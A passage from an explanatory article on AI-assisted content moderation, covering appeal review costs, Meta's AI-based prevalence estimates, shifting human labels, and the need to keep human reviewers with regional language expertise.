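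Human review of appeals is expensive because users can file any number of them. A platform could reduce the cost by letting a model restore clearly harmless posts and having a person review every appeal the model proposes to reject. People who reported a post that stayed up would also need the right to appeal, or appeals would only correct wrongful removals. Appeals would still miss mistakes that users don't contest.

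### Reference labels when few reviewers remain

All these checks depend on people to decide the right answers. If models go from handling half of the review requests to nine tenths, people will handle 80% fewer. The cases left for people will mostly be difficult, so they won't show how well the models handle ordinary posts. Without fresh human labels, a reviewer's mistake could pass from one model to the next even after that reviewer has left.

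The same problem affects Meta's estimates of how much harmful material people see, which it calls prevalence. Meta said in March 2026 that AI would help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. In the following report, it said adult nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and credited language models with finding more of it. The models may well have done so, but if similar models both remove posts and measure what is left, anything they fail to recognise will be missing from both the removals and the estimate. For example, a lone pigeon emoji could stay up and never appear in the estimate of hateful conduct.

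Human labels can change too. The prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked, which affected how they labelled the samples. A model tested before and after such a change could seem to get better or worse even if its decisions stayed the same.

A platform can guard against this by having people relabel a fixed set of older posts whenever it changes its training or its measuring model. It should also reserve a small random share of ordinary cases for people to review, and select those cases before any model has judged them. If a platform handles a million reviews a month, 5,000 reserved cases would be only half a percent.

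Those cases still have to go to people with the right knowledge, like the expert who recognised the cockroach insult in the Tigray study. A platform that has dismissed its Tigrinya and Amharic reviewers can't replace that knowledge in the week a new conflict begins.
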